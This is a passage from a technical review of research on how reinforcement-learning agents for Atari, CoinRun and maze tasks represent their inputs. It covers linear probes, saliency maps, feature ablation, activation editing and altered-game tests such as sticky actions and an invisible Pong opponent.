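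They then added a penalty, σ₁² − σ_d², which discourages the network from concentrating its features in a few directions. When agents learned from recorded Atari games, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%, and improved CQL, a method designed for recorded data, in 11. When agents collected their own data, it raised the median performance of Rainbow, a stronger variant of DQN, by 20.6% but reduced DQN's by 11.5%.

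A higher rank isn't always better. Norton's winning Pong agent, for example, had only three active units in one layer. To tell a network that needs few features from a damaged one, researchers have to check whether its features still support good play or accurate value estimates.

### Few dimensions among the states

A small policy might also be enough because an agent encounters only a small part of the possible situations. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) studied this in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* using manifolds, which are curved surfaces of any dimension. For example, the surface of a cylinder is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, since an angle and a height specify any point on it.

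One proof covers very wide policy networks with one hidden layer that control a deterministic system. Over a short time, the states that these policies reach from a given starting point lie close to a manifold with at most 2d + 1 dimensions, where d is the number of quantities the agent controls. For a simulated cheetah with six controlled joints, the limit is 13, no matter how many numbers describe its state. The estimated dimension was below the limit in all four simulated robot tasks tested.

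Another test used a system with one control and between 3 and 10 state dimensions, which a suitable controller could steer to any state. Across 1,000 randomly chosen policies of the kind the paper's theorem covers, the estimated dimension of the states reached never exceeded 3.

This makes the success of small policies less surprising, since a policy only has to work in the states it reaches. But a function with few input dimensions can still be complicated, as the zigzag on a single input shows. An ordinary network also may not take advantage of the low dimension. In simulated tasks with a dog-like robot, a standard agent failed to learn, while an agent with one layer designed to exploit this structure did far better.

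Tiwari and colleagues measured states rather than hidden layers, and only in continuous control. Their theorem assumes smooth motion and continuous actions, so it doesn't apply to Atari games, where sprites can appear or vanish suddenly and actions are combinations of buttons.

### Reading game facts from Atari encoders

A linear probe needs correct labels, such as the ball's true position on each screen. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, took these labels from the console's memory. They used annotated versions of the games' code to work out which bytes hold which facts, and labelled just over 300 variables across 22 games.

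They froze each encoder and trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, for every variable, using 35,000 screens for training and another 10,000 for testing. Each probe takes 256 features as input and predicts the variable's exact value, which is one byte and so has 256 possibilities. They report the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines how often the probe is right when it predicts a value with the share of that value's occurrences it finds.

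All the encoders had roughly the same convolutional architecture but differed in training:

- One kept its random starting weights.
- Another was an autoencoder, and a third learned to predict the next screen.
- CPC and ST-DIM learned to tell which screens belong close together in time. ST-DIM, which Anand and colleagues introduced, also compares small patches of the screen.
- A supervised network learned directly from the labels, which gives a rough upper limit.

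The table shows average F1 scores on screens from games played by trained PPO agents. The majority guess always predicts a variable's most common value.

| Type of variable | Majority guess | Supervised | Untrained | Autoencoder | Next screen | CPC | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects, such as balls and missiles | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
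| Position of the player's character | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Displays, such as the score, clock and lives | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Averaged over the 22 games, the untrained network scored 0.38 and ST-DIM 0.62. Anand and colleagues also probed the PPO agents themselves, whose features scored 0.27. These features scored lower than the untrained network's in 20 games, tied with them in Asteroids and scored higher only in Tennis.

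| Game | PPO agent's game score | Majority guess, F1 | Untrained network, F1 | PPO agent, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Qbert | 30,590 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

The agent in Montezuma's Revenge never scored, so it had no reward to learn from, which explains its result. But the Pong agent won every point, and a linear probe still could recover hardly anything about the positions of the ball and paddles from its features.

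This fits poorly with the idea that a trained encoder extracts the sprites' positions and a small controller uses them to choose actions. In Pong, the best move depends mostly on whether the ball is above or below the agent's paddle. A ball at height 40 with the paddle at 30 may require the same move as a ball at 90 with the paddle at 80. The network can give both situations the same features, in which case a probe can't recover the position of the ball or the paddle.

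In these agents, the output layer works directly on the 256 features, so training pushes the features towards whatever determines the action. The low probe scores suggest that the encoder already computes part of the decision and discards facts in the process.

Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they tested agents from only one training method. When the probes are scored, an error of one pixel counts as much as an error of 50, so an agent could represent positions approximately and still get a low score. A nonlinear probe might also have found more information.

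### What the untrained network shows

The untrained encoder scored 0.38, while always guessing the most common value scored 0.11. Random convolutional filters scramble the image but preserve much of its information, and a linear probe can recover some of it. So a probe's success at recovering the game score or an enemy's position from a trained network is not by itself evidence that the network learned to represent it during training.

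This gives some support to claim (b), that the features are shallow functions of the image, because fairly informative features for displays and larger objects don't have to be learned. But for small objects, the untrained network scored 0.13, barely above the majority guess. The supervised network's 0.65 shows that the screen does contain this information. The support is therefore weakest for objects such as balls and missiles, which are often what an agent most needs to track. The untrained network also still has several layers, like the random filters in the Breakout experiments.

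A linear probe can score low even when the information is present. The untrained network scored lower on Pong than on any of the other 21 games. Yet Norton's agents, which used a different encoder and input format, learned to win at Pong with random convolutional layers. Their trained hidden layers must have extracted information about the ball that a linear probe on similar features might miss.

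### Raw pixels and the size of the probe

Another control is to run the same probe on the raw pixels. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied this control to two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on Breakout and Pong. A world model is a network that predicts what the game will show next. It doesn't choose actions, so the study provides only indirect evidence about policies.

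Zhang's probes predict a number instead of choosing a byte, and R² measures their accuracy. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse than that. The table shows the results for linear probes in Breakout, using each model's best layer.

| Input to the probe | Paddle position | Score | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
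| Raw pixels | 0.9989 | 0.9998 | −1.31 | −0.48 |
| Untrained model | −1.14 | −1.18 | −1.21 | −1.22 |
| IRIS | 0.9994 | 1.0000 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DIAMOND | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The raw-pixel row shows that a weighted sum of the pixels nearly matches the near-perfect results for the paddle and score, so only the results for the ball are very informative about the models. In Pong, where the background is simpler, the best linear probes reached about 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

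The probe's failure to recover the ball's position from raw pixels is less conclusive than it looks, because a weighted sum of pixels can locate a ball on an empty background. In a row of four pixels where only the ball's pixel is lit, for example, the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 return its column exactly. The bricks in Breakout make this harder, but the probe may also have overfitted because it had too few examples. Each probe learned from 8,000 frames, while a 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers. Strongly negative scores are a typical sign of this kind of overfitting, and probes trained on shuffled labels also scored about −0.5.

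In IRIS, a first stage converts the image into 16 codes, and ten more layers predict how these will change. A probe could read the ball's horizontal position from the first stage with an R² of 0.83, and the later layers raised this only to 0.85. Most of the recognition therefore seems to happen early. Zhang suggests that the later layers handle motion and prediction, which probes on single frames can't fully test.

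The size of the probe also matters, because a large probe can compute a fact that the network never computed. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a probe with two hidden layers scored 0.91. The layer clearly contains the information, but it is hard to tell how much of the computation the probe did. Anand and colleagues' linear probes were also fairly large, with 65,792 parameters per variable (256 × 256 weights and 256 constants). By contrast, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which looks for future moves inside a Sokoban agent, uses probes with 160 or 1,440 weights and a baseline to check whether the probes could learn the answer on their own.

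### Facts that the network may not use

A probe can pass all these controls and still decode information that has no influence on the agent's actions. In DQN, for example, at least 494 of the 512 independent directions in the output layer's input have no effect on its output. If the last hidden layer encodes the score along one of those directions, a probe can read the score perfectly, but changing the activations along that direction leaves every action value the same.

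In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) found a less extreme example in trained DQNs, before the labels for linear probes existed. For each game, they recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 situations. They then used t-SNE to plot each set of activations as a point on a map, with similar sets close together, and coloured the points by facts about the game to see what the clusters had in common.

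In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for oxygen, and loses a life by surfacing without a rescued diver. Situations with a diver on board formed separate clusters, so the network represented whether the submarine carried one. But its value estimates followed the oxygen level and the number of enemies, and didn't rise when a diver was available or on board. The agent never collected more than two divers and scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts.

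The agent had learned not to surface without a diver, so the network did use this information to some extent. Having a diver seems to have affected when the agent surfaced but not its estimate of the situation's value. Whether a network "uses" a fact can therefore depend on which output one examines.

The clusters in Breakout followed the stages of a good strategy. The agent first dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then kept the ball above the bricks, where it scores points safely. Because of an emulator bug, the ball sometimes got through before the tunnel was fully open. These situations formed their own cluster, with values as high as those for an open tunnel. This suggests that the network grouped situations by what was likely to happen next as well as by how the screen looked.

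Zahavy and colleagues conclude that DQN learns an internal model of the game without being trained to. The clusters are weak evidence against claim (c), that the network performs no search through possible futures. An agent that only reacts to the current screens would also pass through these stages, because the ball can't normally get above the bricks until there is a gap. Some clusters may also reflect the screen's appearance. In Pacman, the clusters were sorted by the number of bricks left to eat, and a map of the raw screens might well look similar. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also notes that such a map represents only one agent, which makes it hard to compare agents this way.

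Probing takes much less compute than training an agent, and *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explores using probes instead to compare encoders. But probes can miss differences in performance. LeWorldModel's developers reported that it planned less well than a rival model in a navigation task called TwoRoom, even though probes of its features did at least as well. When *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) repeated the probes under identical conditions, the two models' R² values for the agent's position were 0.9977 and 0.9971. The PPO agent in Pong is an even clearer case, since a linear probe found almost nothing in an agent with a perfect game score.

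Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the directions that probes had found for the ball and the paddle, by shifting the activations in one layer along each direction. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these directions, but a large enough shift in almost any direction could disturb the predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Stronger evidence would be that a shift towards "ball further left" makes the model predict a ball further left and leaves everything else unchanged.

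## Saliency maps and ablation of features inside the network

Probes alone can't show which facts affect an agent's actions, so researchers have to change the image and watch the output, or edit the network itself.

### Blurring one patch at a time

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a version for Atari agents:

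1. Run the agent on a frame and record its raw output for each action, before the softmax.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame. Leave the rest of the frame and all earlier frames as they were.
3. Run the network again and measure how much the outputs changed.
4. Repeat with patches centred on every fifth pixel in each direction.

If z and z′ are the outputs before and after the blur, the saliency of the patch is

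S = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

where the sum runs over the actions. The frames are 80 × 80 pixels, so one map takes 256 blurred copies.

If the outputs for two actions are (2, 1) and blurring the ball changes them to (1, 2), then S = 1 and the agent now prefers the other action. A blur that changes them to (3, 2) also gives S = 1, but the softmax turns (3, 2) into the same probabilities as (2, 1). Greydanus and colleagues used the raw outputs because the maps were sharper, but a bright patch in these maps doesn't always mean a changed decision.

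The agents had four convolutional layers and a recurrent layer of 256 units. In Space Invaders, the saliency maps highlighted a single alien before the agent shot it, which suggests that the agent aimed at individual targets. In Ms. Pac-Man, which the agents played poorly, the maps of several partly trained agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts.

The Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, and did not highlight the ball. Greydanus and colleagues infer that the agent had learned a precise series of moves against a predictable opponent, which would be a very simple policy. The agent may still have used the ball's path, because the blur only affects the current frame and the recurrent layer may already hold enough information about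 that path. In a preliminary test, shrinking this layer's memory by 1% had the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle.

They also tested the method on a case with a known answer. They added pixels to the top of each frame that encoded an expert's most likely action, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random pixels instead. All the agents reached human level and their play looked similar, but the maps clearly distinguished the agents that relied on the hints from the controls. The method can therefore find a strong planted cue, though most questions about Atari agents are harder to answer.

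### Explanations that failed a test

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations of their own on agents with the same network design as the 2015 DQN. They used three kinds of saliency map, including the blurring method, and ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter change the game's state directly.

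Saliency maps for a Breakout agent were bright at tunnels through the wall, and the first explanation was that the agent aims at them. If so, when the bricks are shifted sideways, the bright patch should move with the tunnel and stay about as bright. Instead, the patch became fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the pattern either. The network's response evidently depended on where the tunnel was. This is compatible with claim (b), that features are shallow functions of the image, since a feature that matched a stored picture of a gap in one place would also depend on the tunnel's position. However, the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at tunnels.

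In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, perhaps because the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, occasionally reset it to zero, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, often because it died early. The saliency of the score stayed much the same, so the maps couldn't predict how much a change would reduce the reward.

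They were right that the score mattered, though. An agent that plays much worse when someone alters the scoreboard is using a shortcut, or at least can't ignore an irrelevant display. It is less clear whether the agent had memorised a route, because showing a score of 3,000 early in the game may produce screens unlike any it saw in training.

The last explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, which seemed brighter on the saliency maps. When the experimenters moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was close to zero for all five enemies (between −0.06 and 0.04). The agent may still have avoided nearby enemies, but the brightness of the maps was not evidence that it did.

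*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises a different objection, that explanations of a network's outputs may highlight irrelevant features when different outputs earn the same reward. This is a bigger problem for working out what the task requires than for working out what the network computes, because an output can depend on a feature that doesn't affect the reward.

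Even a perfectly accurate saliency map couldn't settle claim (a), that the decision is nearly linear given good features. Suppose a network's output depends on two pixels, x and y, each either 0 (dark) or 1 (lit), and removing a pixel means setting it to 0. One network outputs x + y. Another outputs 1 if exactly one pixel is lit and 0 otherwise. In both networks, removing a lit pixel changes the output by 1, and removing a dark pixel changes nothing. Their saliency maps are therefore identical on all four possible images, even though the first network computes a weighted sum and no weighted sum can compute the second network's output.

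### Which objects agents rely on during training

More recent work tries to make saliency maps less dependent on the viewer's judgement. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of the pixels in each object and call the object's share of the total the agent's "attention" to it. They measure this throughout training on a fixed set of frames.

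Their main method divides a network's output among the units of the last hidden layer, then traces each unit's share back to the pixels. For example, if one unit contributes 60% of the output and half of that comes from the ball, and another contributes 40% and a quarter of that comes from the ball, the ball's share of the output is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 40%.

Ten agents were trained with each of four algorithms (DQN, its variant QR-DQN, A2C and PPO) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. All the agents had the same network architecture. In Breakout, their attention first moved from the bricks and displayed score to the ball and paddle, before their results had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of attention rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed around 20% for A2C and PPO.

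Changing the colour of the bricks tested whether this difference mattered. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO were hardly affected. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of them. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO had all reached final scores of about 400, so agents with the same architecture and similar scores can rely on different parts of the screen. A finding about how one Breakout network works may therefore not apply to another.

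In a custom version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues added a second ball that earned no reward. Agents still gave it some attention, and in tests where they could hit only one of the two balls, they sometimes hit the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the agents' preferences. A trained network can therefore compute responses that the task doesn't require.

These experiments compare a saliency map with an agent's behaviour, because nobody has an independent account of what the network computes. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, want to test explanation methods on a machine whose workings they know completely. They built two Atari 2600 emulators that match a reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on all 64 games they tried.

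Many explanation methods need gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. A console works in discrete steps, so its gradients are mostly zero or undefined. The new emulators replace them with

soft + sg(hard − soft)

where "hard" is the console's exact value, "soft" is a smooth approximation, and sg marks a term that counts towards the value but not towards the gradient. With hard = 1 and soft = 0.8, the value is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, which is exact, while the gradient is that of the smooth version.

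In Space Invaders, the joystick moves a cannon, but an ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is zero everywhere because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number. A saliency map based on this gradient would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect. With a smooth version of the position, the whole gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. The sensitivity of the cannon's rightward movement was +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left, and 0 for pushing up or down.

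Maier and colleagues' result is a warning that an explanation method can miss a real cause altogether, but they haven't yet ranked methods or applied any to a trained agent. They also cite Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied standard neuroscience methods to the type of processor used in this console, including lesioning, which means destroying parts and observing what stops working. The results looked meaningful but did not reveal how the processor is organised. Ablation of a neural network could mislead in the same way.

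### Removing hazard detectors from a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random. The agent has five convolutional and three dense layers. It has no memory, so it chooses each action from a single 64 × 64 image, which shows its current speed in a corner.

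They looked for features in the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. First they measured how much each activation contributed to the agent's estimate of its chance of success. If A holds the layer's activations and F is everything that the later layers compute from them, the contributions are

A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This increases all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of each along the way. The contributions sum to F(A) − F(0). For example, if F(a, b) = ab and the activations are 2 and 3, each contributes 3 to the total of 6. Neither would produce anything alone, so these numbers, like saliency maps, can hide how features combine.

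A second step, non-negative matrix factorisation, grouped the contributions into a few directions, most of them close to single channels. The researchers labelled the directions by looking at the image patches that produced the strongest responses. Some responded to buzzsaws, for instance, and others to coins or enemies moving left.

To remove a feature with direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

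P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of the input along v. The next layer then computes the same thing however strongly the feature responds. If v is a single channel, this just sets that channel's outgoing weights to zero. They tested each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
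| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. Removing the enemy feature had a similarly specific effect, though failures from enemies moving right also rose, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results are much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted a particular failure and then produced it.

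The last row shows that the edit only partly removed the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. If the agent couldn't detect them at all, it should fail on about 32% of levels. Removing the feature produced only 39% of the expected increase in failures. Further edits raised this to about 50%, but could not raise it more without harming the agent in other ways. So the network must also detect buzzsaws by other means.

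Hilton and colleagues think CoinRun requires little visual ability and that the network may recognise objects from small arrangements of pixels. The network's mistakes support this. For example, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall briefly raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%, as a coin would. A unit in the third convolutional layer receives input from at most 24 × 24 pixels, so it can only respond to local patterns. This fits claim (b) fairly well, although three layers can compute much more than a comparison with one stored picture.

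The evidence for claim (a) is weaker. Two more convolutional layers and two hidden dense layers lie between these features and the action. The features in the later convolutional layers seemed to be combinations of objects and were hard for the researchers to decipher. A weighted sum of the object features might have been enough to play well, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Readable features and varied levels

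Hilton and colleagues found readable features only in agents trained on many game levels. They propose a "diversity hypothesis" that readable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has few visual patterns and simple rules. The hypothesis would therefore explain why the readable features were object detectors and why the earlier and later layers were harder to interpret.

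They tested the idea by varying the number of training levels and training two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features consistently responded to the same objects and affected the estimated chance of success in a sensible way. The figures in the table are averages over the two agents, and those in the last column are also averaged over the two researchers.

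| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so the training score would not have revealed the difference. The judgements of readability were rough, and for one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues consider the hypothesis highly unproven.

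If it is correct, agents trained on a standard Atari game should have few readable features, because the game presents nearly the same screens every time. That would fit the poor results of linear probes on PPO agents and the Breakout agent's dependence on the position of a tunnel. But having few readable features would not mean that those agents compute something complicated. An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level from irrelevant background objects. A countdown is about as simple as a value estimate can be, yet the features behind it were among the hardest to read.

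### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect an agent by editing what its network represents. The agent, trained by Langosco and colleagues, has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. It moves through random mazes towards a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares during training.

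When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner forked. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A logistic regression predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the fork to the cheese. A short formula therefore describes only part of the agent's choice.

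About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. By looking at them, the researchers found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations of these 11 channels with activations from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels affect the agent mostly through the cheese's position, but the 11% indicates that they also carry other information.

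The effect was much smaller away from the forks. Across every open square in 30 mazes, the replacements changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese's position was random and 0.88% when it was the same. Replacing 11 other randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively.

The researchers then set a single activation in one of the cheese channels to +5.5. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the real cheese was somewhere else. They measured the effect of such edits with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to the target:

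P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing one channel gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. An agent choosing among its five actions at random would score 0.2.

These numbers are not success rates, because an agent that gave every move on a ten-step path a probability of 0.647 would follow the path exactly 1.3% of the time, but could still reach the target by a detour. Editing worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese that they didn't find.

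They also subtracted the whole layer's activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this difference from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, often as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference instead, so that it was present twice, had no effect. If the action outputs were linear in these activations, adding and subtracting the difference would shift them by equal amounts in opposite directions. This is some evidence that the later layers respond nonlinearly, although the effect of adding could also be hard to see if the agent already strongly preferred the cheese.

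### From one feature to the whole policy

If the simple view is right, we would expect to find object detectors that change an agent's actions predictably. But an agent that reacts to the screen and one that searches through possible futures both need to detect hazards and goals, so editing a detector would affect both. Supporting claim (c), that the network performs no such search, requires evidence about what happens after detection.

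Ablation can also understate what a network uses. Suppose an agent jumps when max(d₁, d₂) is above ½, and both detectors output 1 for a buzzsaw. Removing either one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest the agent uses neither. The CoinRun agent still had some ability to avoid buzzsaws after ablation, which shows that such duplication occurs in practice.

Hilton et al. and Mini et al. edited the features they had found and left the rest of the network alone. To show that those features are the whole basis of a decision, researchers would have to keep them, replace all other activations with ones from unrelated screens, and find that the agent still acts as before.

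The maze agent's cheese channels would certainly fail such a test, because the right first move also depends on the walls, and moving one wall far from the agent can reverse that move. Some part of the network has to combine the walls with the position of the cheese. It might trace a route outwards from the cheese, a few squares per layer, which would be the kind of iterated computation that claim (c) rules out. Or it might use a rule of thumb, such as heading for the top right and turning towards the cheese when it is near. The weaker control over distant targets fits a rule of thumb somewhat better, but nobody has traced this part of the network. Researchers studying Sokoban agents have come closer to tracing this kind of step by ablating channels that represent planned moves.

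## Testing agents on altered games

Researchers can also edit the game instead of the network. Suppose an agent relies on a simple cue that happened to predict the right action throughout training. If researchers change the game so that the cue no longer predicts the right action, but keep the task just as easy, the agent's score should fall sharply. An agent that relies on what the task depends on should play about as well as before.

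### Policies that ignore the screen

In the extreme case, an agent could get a high score without using the screen at all. ALE originally started every game in the same state and added no randomness, so the same sequence of button presses always led to the same result. An agent could memorise a good sequence and replay it.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm that exploits the lack of randomness in the games. It stores the histories of actions and observations it has tried in a tree, along with the rewards that followed. Trying an action once at a given point is enough to learn its result. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best history so far and replays it, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one.

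The table compares the Brute with DQN and Blob-PROST, the linear learner that uses offsets between coloured blobs. Each agent played for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | The Brute | Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
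| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |

The Brute roughly doubled DQN's score in two games but hardly scored in Freeway. Machado and colleagues also cite a 2015 comparison, which used a different protocol, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

A memorised sequence of actions does not fit well with the view that a network mostly recognises the image and then makes a simple decision. A list of 1,000 choices among 18 actions takes about 520 bytes, so measured by description length it is simpler than even the six-neuron controllers. But replaying the list involves no image recognition, so the actions are not chosen using features of the image.

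The Brute's scores show that a high score in the deterministic version of ALE can't rule out memorisation, but they don't show that DQN memorised its games.

Machado and colleagues therefore proposed "sticky actions". At each step, the emulator ignores the agent's choice with a fixed probability, usually 25%, and repeats the previous action. This matters only when the agent chose a new action, so a memorised sequence with m switches runs exactly as planned with probability 0.75ᵐ, which is about 6% for 10 switches and less than one in a million for 50. An agent that uses the screen can correct for the delay, but the Brute fails under such small random disturbances.

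A 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, found a similar contrast between two versions of an evolved network. The version trained on the deterministic games did much worse after mild randomness was added. The version trained with some randomness scored lower on the deterministic games but handled the added randomness better.

Changing these settings can greatly affect an ordinary deep agent's scores too. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained PPO agents with the older settings and with newer ones that include sticky actions. With the newer settings, the average score fell from 13,297 to 790 in Kangaroo but rose from 51 to 102 in Bowling. The two setups also differ in how many frames each action lasts and in whether training caps large rewards, so memorisation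 may explain little of the difference in scores.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Sticky actions defeat a memorised sequence, but an agent can still use the screen and rely on the wrong part of it. Delfosse and colleagues found an example in Pong, one of the simplest Atari games, while testing agents whose reasoning people can inspect. They call these Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, because everything the agent uses has to pass through a list of quantities with known meanings:

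1. A program lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, previous position, size and colour. In the experiments, it took these from the console's memory.
2. Fixed functions compute relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, or an object's speed.
3. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units learns to choose an action from these numbers. VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree.

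The agents trained for 20 million frames on nine games. The table compares them with PPO agents that used the Nature CNN's architecture. For the agents in the "selected inputs" column, the researchers removed inputs they considered irrelevant and, in some games, such as Kangaroo and Skiing, also added their own rewards during training.

| Game | PPO on images | Concept agent, all inputs | Concept agent, selected inputs |
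|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

All three agents won easily at Pong, and their scores showed no sign of a problem. But when the researchers read the tree of the concept agent with all inputs, they found that the agent chose its moves by comparing the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

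This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames over 100,000 frames of random play, and found a correlation of r = 0.996. The typical error in predicting one height from the other with a straight line is

σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the height being predicted. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels that the player's paddle can cover, σ is about 45 pixels and the error about 4. The player's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that knows only where the opponent is can return most shots. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

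The researchers then made the opponent invisible but left it playing as usual. The ball was still visible, so the task was no harder for an agent that followed the ball. The concept agents and the PPO agents fell to the level of random play, and several DQN agents failed similarly.

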